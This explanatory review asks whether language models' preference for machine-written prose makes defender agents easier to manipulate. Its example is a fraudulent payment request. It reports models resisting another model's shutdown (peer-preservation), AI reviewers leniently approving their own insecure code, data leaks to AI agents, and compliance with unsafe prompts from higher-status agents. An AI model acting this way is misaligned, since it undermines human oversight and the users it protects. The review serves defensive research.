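Developers can influence how a model treats other AIs through written principles as well as training tasks. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, generally prioritizes not undermining appropriate human oversight over Claude's other aims when they conflict. Secretly disabling another model's shutdown mechanism would clearly go against this. Open refusals, like those of Claude Haiku 4.5, are less clear-cut, because people know about them and can still carry out the shutdown themselves.

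Kahn notes that Claude's constitution also says Anthropic will try to preserve the weights of its retired models. This might suggest to Claude that deleting a model is a serious matter, although the constitution doesn't explicitly tell it to preserve copies of itself or other AIs. But the constitution can't be the general cause of peer-preservation, since models from OpenAI, Google and three Chinese developers behaved similarly.

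## Whether the bias makes defending AIs easier to turn

An adversarial agent might not need to appeal to shared identity at all. If a defender responds better to machine-written text in general, a well-written request could be enough, and neither agent would have to mention that it is an AI. Take the defender that approves payments, and suppose the stranger's message claims that a manager has already approved the transfer. For AI–AI bias to help the stranger, four things would have to be true:

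1. The defender prefers the message to one with the same content that a person wrote.
2. That preference makes the defender more likely to believe the claim about the manager.
3. Believing the claim makes it more likely to approve the transfer.
4. The effect is strong enough to survive the defender's safety training and the company's instructions.

The evidence that models prefer machine prose is strong for product listings and mixed for other texts. For code, which many defending AIs would have to read, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Crupi and colleagues that LLM judges underestimate the correctness of human-written programs. It also cites a 2026 test in which 12 current models reviewed hardware designs. Each model rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. An adversary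 needs a reviewer that passes bad work, and these models mostly erred by rejecting good work, though sabotage that someone has tried to hide is harder to find than a bug.

### What an 8-to-1 preference could do

Laurito and colleagues found that models chose GPT-4's product listings 89% of the time. Between options of equal merit, that is odds of 0.89 to 0.11, or about 8 to 1. Suppose a defender accepts a certain harmful request 1% of the time when a person writes it. If machine prose multiplied the odds of acceptance by the same factor, then

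new odds = (0.01 ÷ 0.99) × (0.89 ÷ 0.11) = 0.082

new acceptance rate = 0.082 ÷ (1 + 0.082) = 7.6%

With a win share of 60%, the models' average for GPT-3.5's abstracts, the factor is only 1.5, and acceptance rises to about 1.5%. The calculation doesn't subtract the human baseline from the models' win share because it compares two messages to the same defender, rather than comparing a defender with a human reviewer.

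For an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts, an increase in the success rate from 1% to 7.6% would raise the chance of at least one success from about 40% to 98%.

Nobody has tested whether the factor carries over from listings to harmful requests, and there is good reason to expect that most of it would not. A shopper choosing between identical kettles at $30.00 and $29.99 will almost always take the cheaper one, but the same discount would hardly ever persuade someone to buy a kettle they had decided against. When two options are otherwise equal, the win share measures how consistently a small advantage decides the choice. It is weak evidence of how much that advantage would weigh against a serious objection. A defender considering a harmful request has strong reasons to refuse, so style would have to outweigh far more than it does in a choice between two listings for the same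 product.

The experiment by Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo on the price of a sentence shows that preferences between nearly equal options can be misleading. At equal prices, GPT-4o preferred the scarce headphones 95% of the time, or odds of 19 to 1. Multiplying the odds of accepting the harmful request by 19 would raise acceptance from 1% to 16%. Yet a 1.6% price increase canceled the preference for the headphones.

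Position bias makes the estimate even less stable. If position decided a fifth of the choices between listings, an overall win share of 89% would mean models chose the machine version in almost 99% of the pairs they decided by content. The odds would be 79 to 1, and the predicted acceptance rate would rise from 7.6% to 44%.

The calculation also assumes that the defender has the same 1% chance of accepting every harmful request. The overall rate would rise less if the defender always refused 98 requests out of 100 and had a 50% chance of accepting each of the other two. Multiplying the odds by eight would raise acceptance of those two to 89% and leave the rest at zero, so the overall rate would go from 1% to only 1.8%.

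Some of the effect could also be lost at each step between preference and action. If belief, action and safety training each halved the shift in log-odds, an eightfold increase in the odds would shrink to a 1.3-fold increase, and acceptance would rise from 1% to 1.3%.

### Liking a message and believing it

A model can prefer the style of one text and still accept the claims of another. Chen, Jin and colleagues found no self-preference when models answered factual questions from passages. They also report that factual accuracy influenced the answers even when the models had no prior knowledge of the subject. This evidence is indirect, because self-preference is a model's preference for its own text rather than for AI-generated text in general, but it suggests that style matters less when a model has to use the content of what it reads.

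Wan and colleagues likewise found that a web page's relevance affected which side of a question a model took much more than its style did. The style that misleads models also seems to depend on the task. According to *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025), formal and objective falsehoods mislead models more when they have to match facts, while narrative and subjective ones mislead them more when they have to reason through several steps. An adversary therefore can't rely on one style to make every claim more believable.

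Other results make a link between style and belief more plausible. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen et al.) found that models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to emotional appeals. A chatbot can easily write credible-sounding text whether or not the claims in it are true.

Well-made falsehoods can deceive models. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 at first identified 95% of the hardest false claims as misinformation, but only 25% by the last round of fabricated evidence. That drop could come from the content of the evidence rather than its style, so it doesn't show that machine-written style makes models easier to deceive.

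### Believing a claim and acting on it

*Beyond Belief* (2026) measures belief and action separately, because a defender might doubt a notice and follow it anyway, or believe it and do nothing. Its tests include 196 false notices that ask the reader to do something, each paired with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organization. The models can act on the notices with simulated tools, so a researcher can compare what a model says about a notice with what it does.

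Chu and Huang found that models often respond to evidence about a partner but choose the wrong action. They wrote 36 pairs of histories in which the model's earlier actions were the same but the evidence, or the process that produced it, differed. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice between the two histories in all 36 pairs, but both choices were correct in only 31. In one case, the best policy was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Sonnet chose the performance contract after the success and an even more protective one after the failure.

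If defenders behave like this, a persuasive message could make a defender more trusting without making it do anything harmful. The defender might switch from a check that uses a lot of resources to one that uses a moderate amount. It would approve only if its beliefs changed much more, or if it was already close to approving.

### What models do when the other party is an AI

Some experiments measure actions directly by changing only whether the other party is a person or an AI. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models requests for help in gaining power or taking it from others. In one version the writer was a person, and in the other the writer said it was an AI agent. The odds of refusal were about twice as high for the AI. For control requests that models also tend to refuse but that don't shift power, the odds were only 1.4 times as high for the AI. More capable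 models were more biased against the AI on the requests that did shift power.

Language models wrote all of these requests, including the ones attributed to people, so the experiment measures the effect of the writer's stated identity, not the effect of machine-written prose. The tested models also answered without reasoning first, and they might treat an agent that acts through tools differently from one that only describes itself.

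El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) found the opposite for private data. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, they gave four models confidential records, requested information from those records, and described the recipient as either a human or an AI agent. In plain text, the models leaked private data in 83% of cases when the recipient was a human and 95% when it was an AI agent. These rates are high because the scenarios put pressure on the models. Without that pressure, the leak rate was 12%. When the models had to answer in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, the gap almost disappeared.

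The gap may come from the technical setting more than from the recipient being an AI. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, the model leaked an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary human user, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an AI agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent could be due to chance. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap in the main experiment, but a controlled follow-up didn't confirm it.

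Models thus have no general tendency to comply with AIs. They may treat sending data to software as routine but an AI that seeks power as suspicious. Evidence about advice is also mixed. Models followed a wrong majority slightly more often when its members were labeled as AIs, but *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that human experts influenced them more than other models did. Martorell and colleagues point out that refusing AIs more often than humans gives agents a reason to pose as humans.

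### Ranking instructions by source

Developers train models to give some instructions priority over others according to where they come from, a ranking known as the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the order that OpenAI uses. The system message comes first, followed by the application's developer, the user and finally the output of tools, such as web pages. The model starts with every possible response and works down the order:

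responses still allowed = responses allowed so far that also satisfy the next instruction

If no response can satisfy both an instruction and the higher-priority ones, the model ignores that instruction. Suppose a company's system message forbids skipping checks on large transfers, and a stranger's instruction to skip them arrives as tool output. No response can satisfy both, so the model ignores the stranger's instruction. The rule doesn't depend on how well a message is written, so training a model to follow it should weaken the effect of style.

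Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts like this. Another model wrote the lower-ranked messages and revised them when they failed, and a program checked whether GPT-5 Mini had obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. The training therefore rewarded GPT-5 Mini for disregarding machine-written text specifically. Its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. This tenfold reduction in the odds would slightly more than cancel an eightfold increase from style, but the comparison is rough because the tenfold figure comes from unsafe requests and the eightfold figure from product listings.

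Older models were much worse at this. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave six models pairs of contradictory formatting instructions, such as to write in English and to write in French. When given one instruction alone, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the system message and the user disagreed, the models followed only the system message in 10% to 46% of cases on average. According to research that *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews, telling a model which instructions take priority isn't enough to fix this, and getting it to apply that ranking reliably seems to require training.

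Even a model that ranks instructions perfectly may still have to judge claims. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes the part of a message that asks for something from the part that supplies information. The ranking determines how to treat an instruction such as "Skip the checks," but not whether to believe information such as "The manager approved this transfer at 9:40." If the company has told the defender to pay whatever a manager approves, both paying and refusing remain allowed, and the defender has to decide whether the claim is true. Machine-written prose could still influence that decision, and much of a defender's work involves similar ones.

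The ranking may also be too coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn a few fixed labels, such as system, user and tool. Messages from a trusted colleague's agent and a stranger's agent could arrive under the same label, and the ranking would then give the defender no reason to prefer one over the other.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer a text's source partly from its style, even when the text is labeled as coming from a different source. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) describes earlier research in which models often ignored the formal ranking but complied strongly with social cues of authority or expertise. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents were more likely to comply with unsafe prompts from a higher-status agent than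 from a lower-status one, though some of the prompts were as mild as a request for a dirty joke.

### When allies also write machine prose

A defender will also hear from AIs on its own side. Suppose an adversarial agent argues for the transfer and an allied monitoring agent warns against it, with equally good evidence. If AI authorship makes each message eight times as persuasive, the two effects cancel, and the defender is no more likely to approve the transfer than if people had written both messages.

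Żatuchin's re-analysis supports this argument, because it found a preference that models share and no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. An adversary running on the same model as the defender would therefore gain little over an ally from another developer. The cancellation may not be exact, though, because an adversary can revise its message until it works, while an ally will probably just report what it found.

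Often the defender judges a single request with no opposing message. Machine prose would then make it more lenient toward both allies and adversaries. With the eightfold factor, the chance that it accepts a harmful request would rise from 1% to 7.6%, and the chance that it accepts a legitimate one from 90% to 98.6%. A developer could correct for this by making the defender stricter, but would have to test it on machine-written requests, because testing only on requests from people would leave it too lenient.

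The argument from symmetry is much less reassuring when the warning comes from a person. An accountant might send a hurried email saying that the invoice is fake, and the adversarial agent might answer with three polished paragraphs. The bias would then favor only the agent's message, putting the people the defender is supposed to protect at a disadvantage.

One result from Soffer and colleagues suggests that a lone human objection might not help much. Averaged over three kinds of group, models adopted a wrong answer 16.7% of the time when everyone in their own group gave it. When one member of the other group gave the right answer, the rate rose to 21.4%. The increase was smallest when the groups were AIs and humans. Even then, a correct outsider didn't make models much less likely to conform, as a dissenter usually does with people.

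Ranking inputs by source can protect the accountant if the system treats the email as an instruction from one of the defender's principals. If the email arrives as just another document, it gets no such priority. The accountant could ask a chatbot to rewrite the warning, but then people would need AI writing help to get their own defender to judge their warnings fairly.

### Reviewers that go easy on their own actions

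No published study appears to measure both a model's preference for machine-written prose and its susceptibility to machine-written attacks. The closest evidence concerns models that are lenient when reviewing what they have just done.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of code and other actions. Models rated an action either in the same conversation where they had taken it or in a new one, where it appeared as something the user had supplied. They tended to rate it as safer and more correct when it was part of their own earlier output. In one setting, this made a reviewer five times more likely to approve insecure code. In another, the chance that working code would score higher than broken code fell from 99% to 89%.

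The bias resembles a person's reluctance to admit a mistake more than favoritism toward AIs. It was much weaker, and often absent, when another model had produced the action. Machine style can't explain it, because the action was the same in both conditions. A belief about authorship isn't enough to explain it either, since telling a model that it had written the code usually changed the average score by less than half a point out of ten.

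An outside adversary therefore gains little from this bias, but a company that lets an agent approve its own work has a real problem. Khullar and colleagues also note that a reviewer that lets its own harmful actions through may look as if it is colluding, even though nothing in these experiments required the model to have a plan. There is better evidence that judges favor answers from their own model family, but most of that research is about grading answers, not approving harmful actions.

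### An experiment to test the link

A researcher could test the whole inference by giving defender agents ordinary jobs, such as approving payments, releasing records or reviewing code, and sending them both harmless and harmful requests. People would write half of the requests and models the other half. Each group would then rewrite the other's requests, keeping every claim and roughly the same length, and independent readers would check that the two versions matched. Without this matching, any difference in the defenders' responses could come from content, since *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* found that models write longer and more elaborate messages than people.

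Each request would appear with a human label, an AI label or no label, whoever had written it. Two kinds of author, three labels and two levels of harm make 12 conditions. For each model and label, the main measure would be

style effect = log-odds of accepting the machine version − log-odds of accepting the human version

The requests should range from ones that defenders accept about half the time to ones they almost always refuse. This would test the assumption behind the 7.6% figure, which is that style has as large an effect on clearly harmful requests as on near-ties. If the effect shrinks as requests become more clearly harmful, the factor measured on near-ties overstates it for those requests.

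Detecting changes in how often rare events happen takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 7.6%, the researcher would need about 150 requests in each version. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% would take about 8,000 in each.

A second part would compare AI agents with paid human persuaders. Both would try to talk the same defenders into the same actions in open conversation, with the same information and time limit. These conversations would show how much more dangerous an AI attacker is overall than a human one, whereas the matched messages isolate the effect of style.

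Finally, the researcher would measure each defender's AI–AI bias on product listings and test whether defenders with a larger bias also show a larger style effect on harmful requests. Subtracting the human baseline doesn't affect this correlation, because the baseline is the same for every model. With only five models, the correlation would have to be about 0.96 to have an 80% chance of being detected. With the 24 models that Martorell and colleagues tested, it would have to be about 0.55, though related models would add less information than independent ones. The analysis would also have to account for capability, which could affect both which prose a model prefers and how well it recognizes a harmful request.

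The link would be well supported if defending AIs complied with harmful requests more often when an AI had written them, with claims and labels held fixed, and if the increase was larger in models with more AI–AI bias. If the increase appeared but was unrelated to the bias, AI-written prose would still be a security problem, but tests of the bias with products such as kettles wouldn't show which defenders were vulnerable. If the AI label alone raised compliance, that would point to trust in AIs as such and not to an effect of style. If human persuaders did as well as AI agents, the defenders would be too easy to persuade in general.

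If the style effect appeared only on harmless requests, that would suggest that safety training stops the preference from causing harm. The clearest refutation of the idea that the bias makes defending AIs easier to turn would be a style effect near zero on harmful requests in models that still strongly preferred machine-written listings. The estimate would have to be precise enough to rule out even a 20% increase in the odds of compliance.

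## Ways to reduce the preference

AI–AI bias puts human sellers and job applicants at a disadvantage even if it never leads a defender to approve a harmful request. Developers can try to reduce it by changing the texts the model reads, the way it chooses or the model itself, or by checking its choices afterward.

Most experiments with LLM judges target self-preference, which Żatuchin found to be small compared with models' shared preference for machine-written prose. Stopping GPT-4 from favoring its own listings would hardly help a human seller if GPT-4 favors other models' listings almost as much. Experiments on hiring and search are more relevant here because they compare human text with machine text.

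### Changing the texts

A developer can have another model rewrite every option in the same style, so that the choice can't depend on style. When Chen and colleagues tried this in *Beyond the Surface*, it reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had language models judge their own answers to questions about stories and articles against other models' answers. When the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right, the researchers replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms to make it harder for the judge to recognize. Mistral Small then chose the right answer 34% of the time instead of 27%, and Kimi K2 32% instead of 29%. Paid raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers.

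Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the *other* model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-preference rose, though they had expected it to fall further. Their explanation is that a judge that can't tell the answers apart by style chooses the one it agrees with, which in these cases was its own wrong answer.

Swapping words can reduce accuracy when the judge's own answer is right. With those cases included, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4 percentage points, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. The method also works only if someone knows which text the judge wrote, and an employer screening résumés usually doesn't know this.

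Hiding the author's name is simpler, but it removes the penalty that most judges apply to text labeled as AI-written. They may then choose machine-written text more often, as they did in Haverals and Martin's literary experiment.

A stricter option is to reduce each text to a list of facts. One model could extract the price, capacity and boiling time from two kettle listings, and show the selector only those facts. The selector would then have no prose to favor. If both listings describe the same kettle, the facts are identical and the system should report a tie. This works less well for films or scientific papers, whose merits don't fit into a list of facts. The extracting model can also make mistakes or leave out something that matters to the shopper.

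Rewriting also loses information. A seller might write that a kettle "boils quickly, but the lid is stiff", and a model might turn this into "fast-boiling, with a secure lid", which hides a defect. Rewriting changes style as well. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured 13 features of style in personal stories before and after three models revised them. Asking a model to improve a story shifted these features by an average of 1.11 standard deviations. Asking it only to rewrite the story shifted them by 1.16, in the same directions, and asking it to keep the author's voice still shifted them by 0.76. This may not matter for a product description, but in a writing contest, style is part of what judges should assess.

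### Changing how the model chooses

Showing each pair in both orders is the standard remedy for position bias. It doubles the number of queries but doesn't fully remove the effect of position or reduce the preference for AI-generated prose. When Żatuchin excluded the pairs that selectors had decided by position, win shares changed by an average of 14.5 points and a maximum of 42.4. A developer can make better use of the second query by treating a verdict that changes with the order as a tie and passing the pair to a person.

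Some evidence suggests that asking judges for a verdict on each of several criteria reduces self-preference. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues had LLM judges pick the better of two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most criteria won overall. This was meant to keep a general preference for one answer's style from deciding the whole comparison. Across four models that had strongly favored their own answers, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. The judges could still tell clearly better answers from worse ones about as well as before.

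That average depends heavily on one model. LongCat-Flash-Chat's self-preference fell by 70%, so the average reduction for the other three must have been less than 20%. The paper describes the original method in two ways, as a single choice between the answers and as separate scores for each. If the judges originally scored the answers separately, some of the improvement could come from comparing them directly. Asking judges to reason before choosing didn't help and sometimes made self-preference slightly worse. The criteria method takes more computation because the judge gives five verdicts on each pair.

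Some judges need no such correction, or need the opposite one. In pairs of about equal quality, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in both orders only 19% of the time, compared with 42% for a given answer when other models had written both. This is a 23-point bias against its own work, and a prompt that made it judge that work more harshly would increase the bias.

Bias can also change between versions of a model. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 favored its own answers by 2 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 favored its own by 23. Choosing a judge with little measured bias doesn't raise the cost of each verdict, but a developer has to repeat the measurement after every update.

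Warning the model is the easiest measure, but the results vary widely. Xu and colleagues told models screening résumés not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written them. Self-preference, measured against human-written summaries, fell from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o, from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reminded the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B about self-preference, but none of its biased choices between news summaries changed. The two experiments used different models, tasks and warnings, so it isn't clear why only one of the warnings worked.

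### Changing the model

Developers of search systems can reduce the preference by changing how they train retrievers. Huang and colleagues trained a retriever to reject wrong passages that were as polished as the right answers, which removed most of its bias toward AI text but made it less accurate. Changing the training data can also overcorrect. Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on human-written Wikipedia passages, which gave it an extreme preference for human text.

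Huang and colleagues also tested a correction that requires no retraining. They took 1,100 human passages and their machine rewrites and averaged the difference between the two vectors in each pair. This gave them a direction *n*, scaled to length 1, that roughly represents "machine-written". They then removed that direction from every passage's vector *v*:

corrected vector = *v* − (*v* · *n*) × *n*

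In the earlier three-number example, the third number represented polish, so *n* is (0, 0, 1). The correction changes the machine rewrite's vector from (3, 1, 2) to (3, 1, 0), the same as the human passage's, so both passages score 7.

Real retrievers don't separate style from content so neatly. Averaged over five datasets, the correction left 10% of the original bias in the retriever ANCE, but between 48% and 67% in four others. It reduced the bias in 23 of 25 tests with rewrites by a newer model, Qwen3-32B. The correction requires only one simple calculation per passage.

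Wang and colleagues instead correct a passage's score for its perplexity. They use 128 human passages and their machine rewrites to estimate how much the score changes with each unit of perplexity, and then subtract that effect:

corrected score = original score − effect per unit × perplexity

The effect is usually negative, so the correction raises the scores of less predictable passages more. Suppose the effect is −0.5 per point of perplexity. A machine rewrite with a score of 10 and a perplexity of 2 ends up with 11, and the human original, with a score of 9 and a perplexity of 5, ends up with 11.5. The two passages have the same content, and the retriever now ranks the human one higher.

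All 18 combinations of retriever and dataset in the experiment favored machine text at first, and 10 favored human text after the correction. In five of those, the new bias was larger than the old one. ANCE's relative difference went from −21% to +35% on the same dataset that Wang and colleagues had used to estimate the effect. On a collection of medical papers, every retriever still favored machine text. Search accuracy mostly fell by less than 2 points, but for one retriever it fell by almost 8. If predictability is only one of several causes of the bias, as Xion and Nejdl's results suggest, correcting for perplexity alone is unlikely to work everywhere.

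Chen and colleagues report in *Beyond the Surface* that training two different judge models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. The shared training may simply make the models write alike, and it could also lead them to make more of the same errors.

Barzdukas and colleagues tried to reduce Llama 3.1 8B's bias toward its own news summaries by changing its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The model chose between its own summaries and GPT-3.5's. They counted a choice as biased if the model picked its own summary but most of a panel of three other models preferred GPT-3.5's. They recorded the activations during biased and unbiased choices and calculated the average difference between the two. They then added this difference, called a "steering vector", to the activations while the model judged.

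The two vectors made this way reversed 97% of the biased choices. They also reversed about 90% of the choices where the model had rightly picked its own summary, but only about 20% of those where it had rightly picked GPT-3.5's. In effect, they biased the model against its own summaries. A vector made by a different method also reversed 97% of the biased choices, along with about half of each kind of justified choice.

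Suppose a judge makes 100 choices between its own summary and another. It wrongly picks its own 20 times, rightly picks its own 50 times and rightly picks the other 30 times, so it is right 80 times. The less damaging of the two average-difference vectors would correct about 19 choices and spoil about 50, leaving the judge right only about 49 times. Fine-tuning the model on examples of good choices reversed only 49% of the biased choices, but it also reversed only 11% of the justified choices of its own summary and 8% of the other justified choices, which would raise the total from 80 to about 82. The researchers describe training on all their examples of each kind, so this result may not hold for new summaries.

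### Checking the choice afterward

A majority vote among several models can override one model's bias. Xu and colleagues combined each large résumé-screening model with two small Llama models and used the majority decision. Self-preference fell to 30% for GPT-4o, 23% for Llama 3.3 70B and 29% for DeepSeek-V3, lower than with the warning in every case.

Much of this improvement may come from the small models judging badly. When it votes alone, GPT-4o picks its own summary about 91% of the time. If the other two voters chose at random, the panel would pick that summary about 70% of the time (0.91 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25), and self-preference would halve from 82% to 41%. If they always picked the first summary, they would outvote GPT-4o whenever it disagreed. Self-preference over both orders would then be zero, but the verdicts would be worthless because they would depend only on which summary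 came first.

One of the small models, Llama 3.2 3B, may have been close to this. When Yang and colleagues gave it pairs of answers that differed clearly in quality, it picked the better one only 51% of the time. When the answers were similar in quality, it almost never picked the same one after their order was swapped.

Capable models from different families would make a better panel, but they may all prefer machine-written text, and voting can amplify a shared preference. If three models each choose the machine-written listing 89% of the time and their choices are independent, the majority will choose it 97% of the time. If their choices are perfectly correlated, the figure stays at 89%. A mixed panel can therefore dilute one model's preference for its own text without helping human writers.

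Human readers can supply preferences that differ from the model's. If people judge about 385 randomly chosen pairs without knowing which text is AI-written, a developer can estimate how often people prefer the AI text to within about 5 percentage points. Yang and colleagues assume that an annotation takes two to three minutes at $25 an hour, so having one reader judge each pair would cost roughly $320 to $480. Judging scientific papers would cost far more because experts take longer to read them.

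Having people judge a sample of the pairs measures the bias but doesn't correct the models' choices on the rest. Part of the sample has to be random. If a developer saved money by sending people only the pairs on which the models disagree, people would never see the cases where every model prefers the machine-written text.

### Older models

None of these experiments tested a remedy on the leading models of late 2026. The criteria method has some of the most recent evidence, since one of the four models it was tested on was DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025. Word swapping worked on several models from 2025, including Kimi K2. The résumé experiments used GPT-4o and other models from 2024, and the steering results come from a single small model, also from 2024. The corrections for search were tested mainly on retrievers from 2023 or earlier.

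### Requests from other agents

These remedies mostly affect which text a model prefers. A defender deciding whether to do what another agent asks has a different problem, which some of the remedies could make worse. Hiding authorship might make résumé screening fairer, but a defender needs to know who sent a payment request. Rewriting the request would remove some of its polish, but it could also remove odd phrasing that reveals a fraud, and it would preserve a false claim that a manager had approved the payment. Showing options in both orders doesn't help when there is only one request.

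An AI agent that doesn't prefer AI-written text might still approve a fraudulent payment because the request came from the agent that normally assigns its work. Training it to rank instructions by source addresses that problem more directly, as does having it check with the manager through a separate channel. Human review can help with both this problem and the preference for AI-written text, but the company has to select cases differently for each. Reviewing a random 5% of choices is enough to measure a bias toward AI-written listings, but it has only a 5% chance of catching any given fraudulent transfer. For payments, it makes more sense for a person to review the largest transfers before they are sent.
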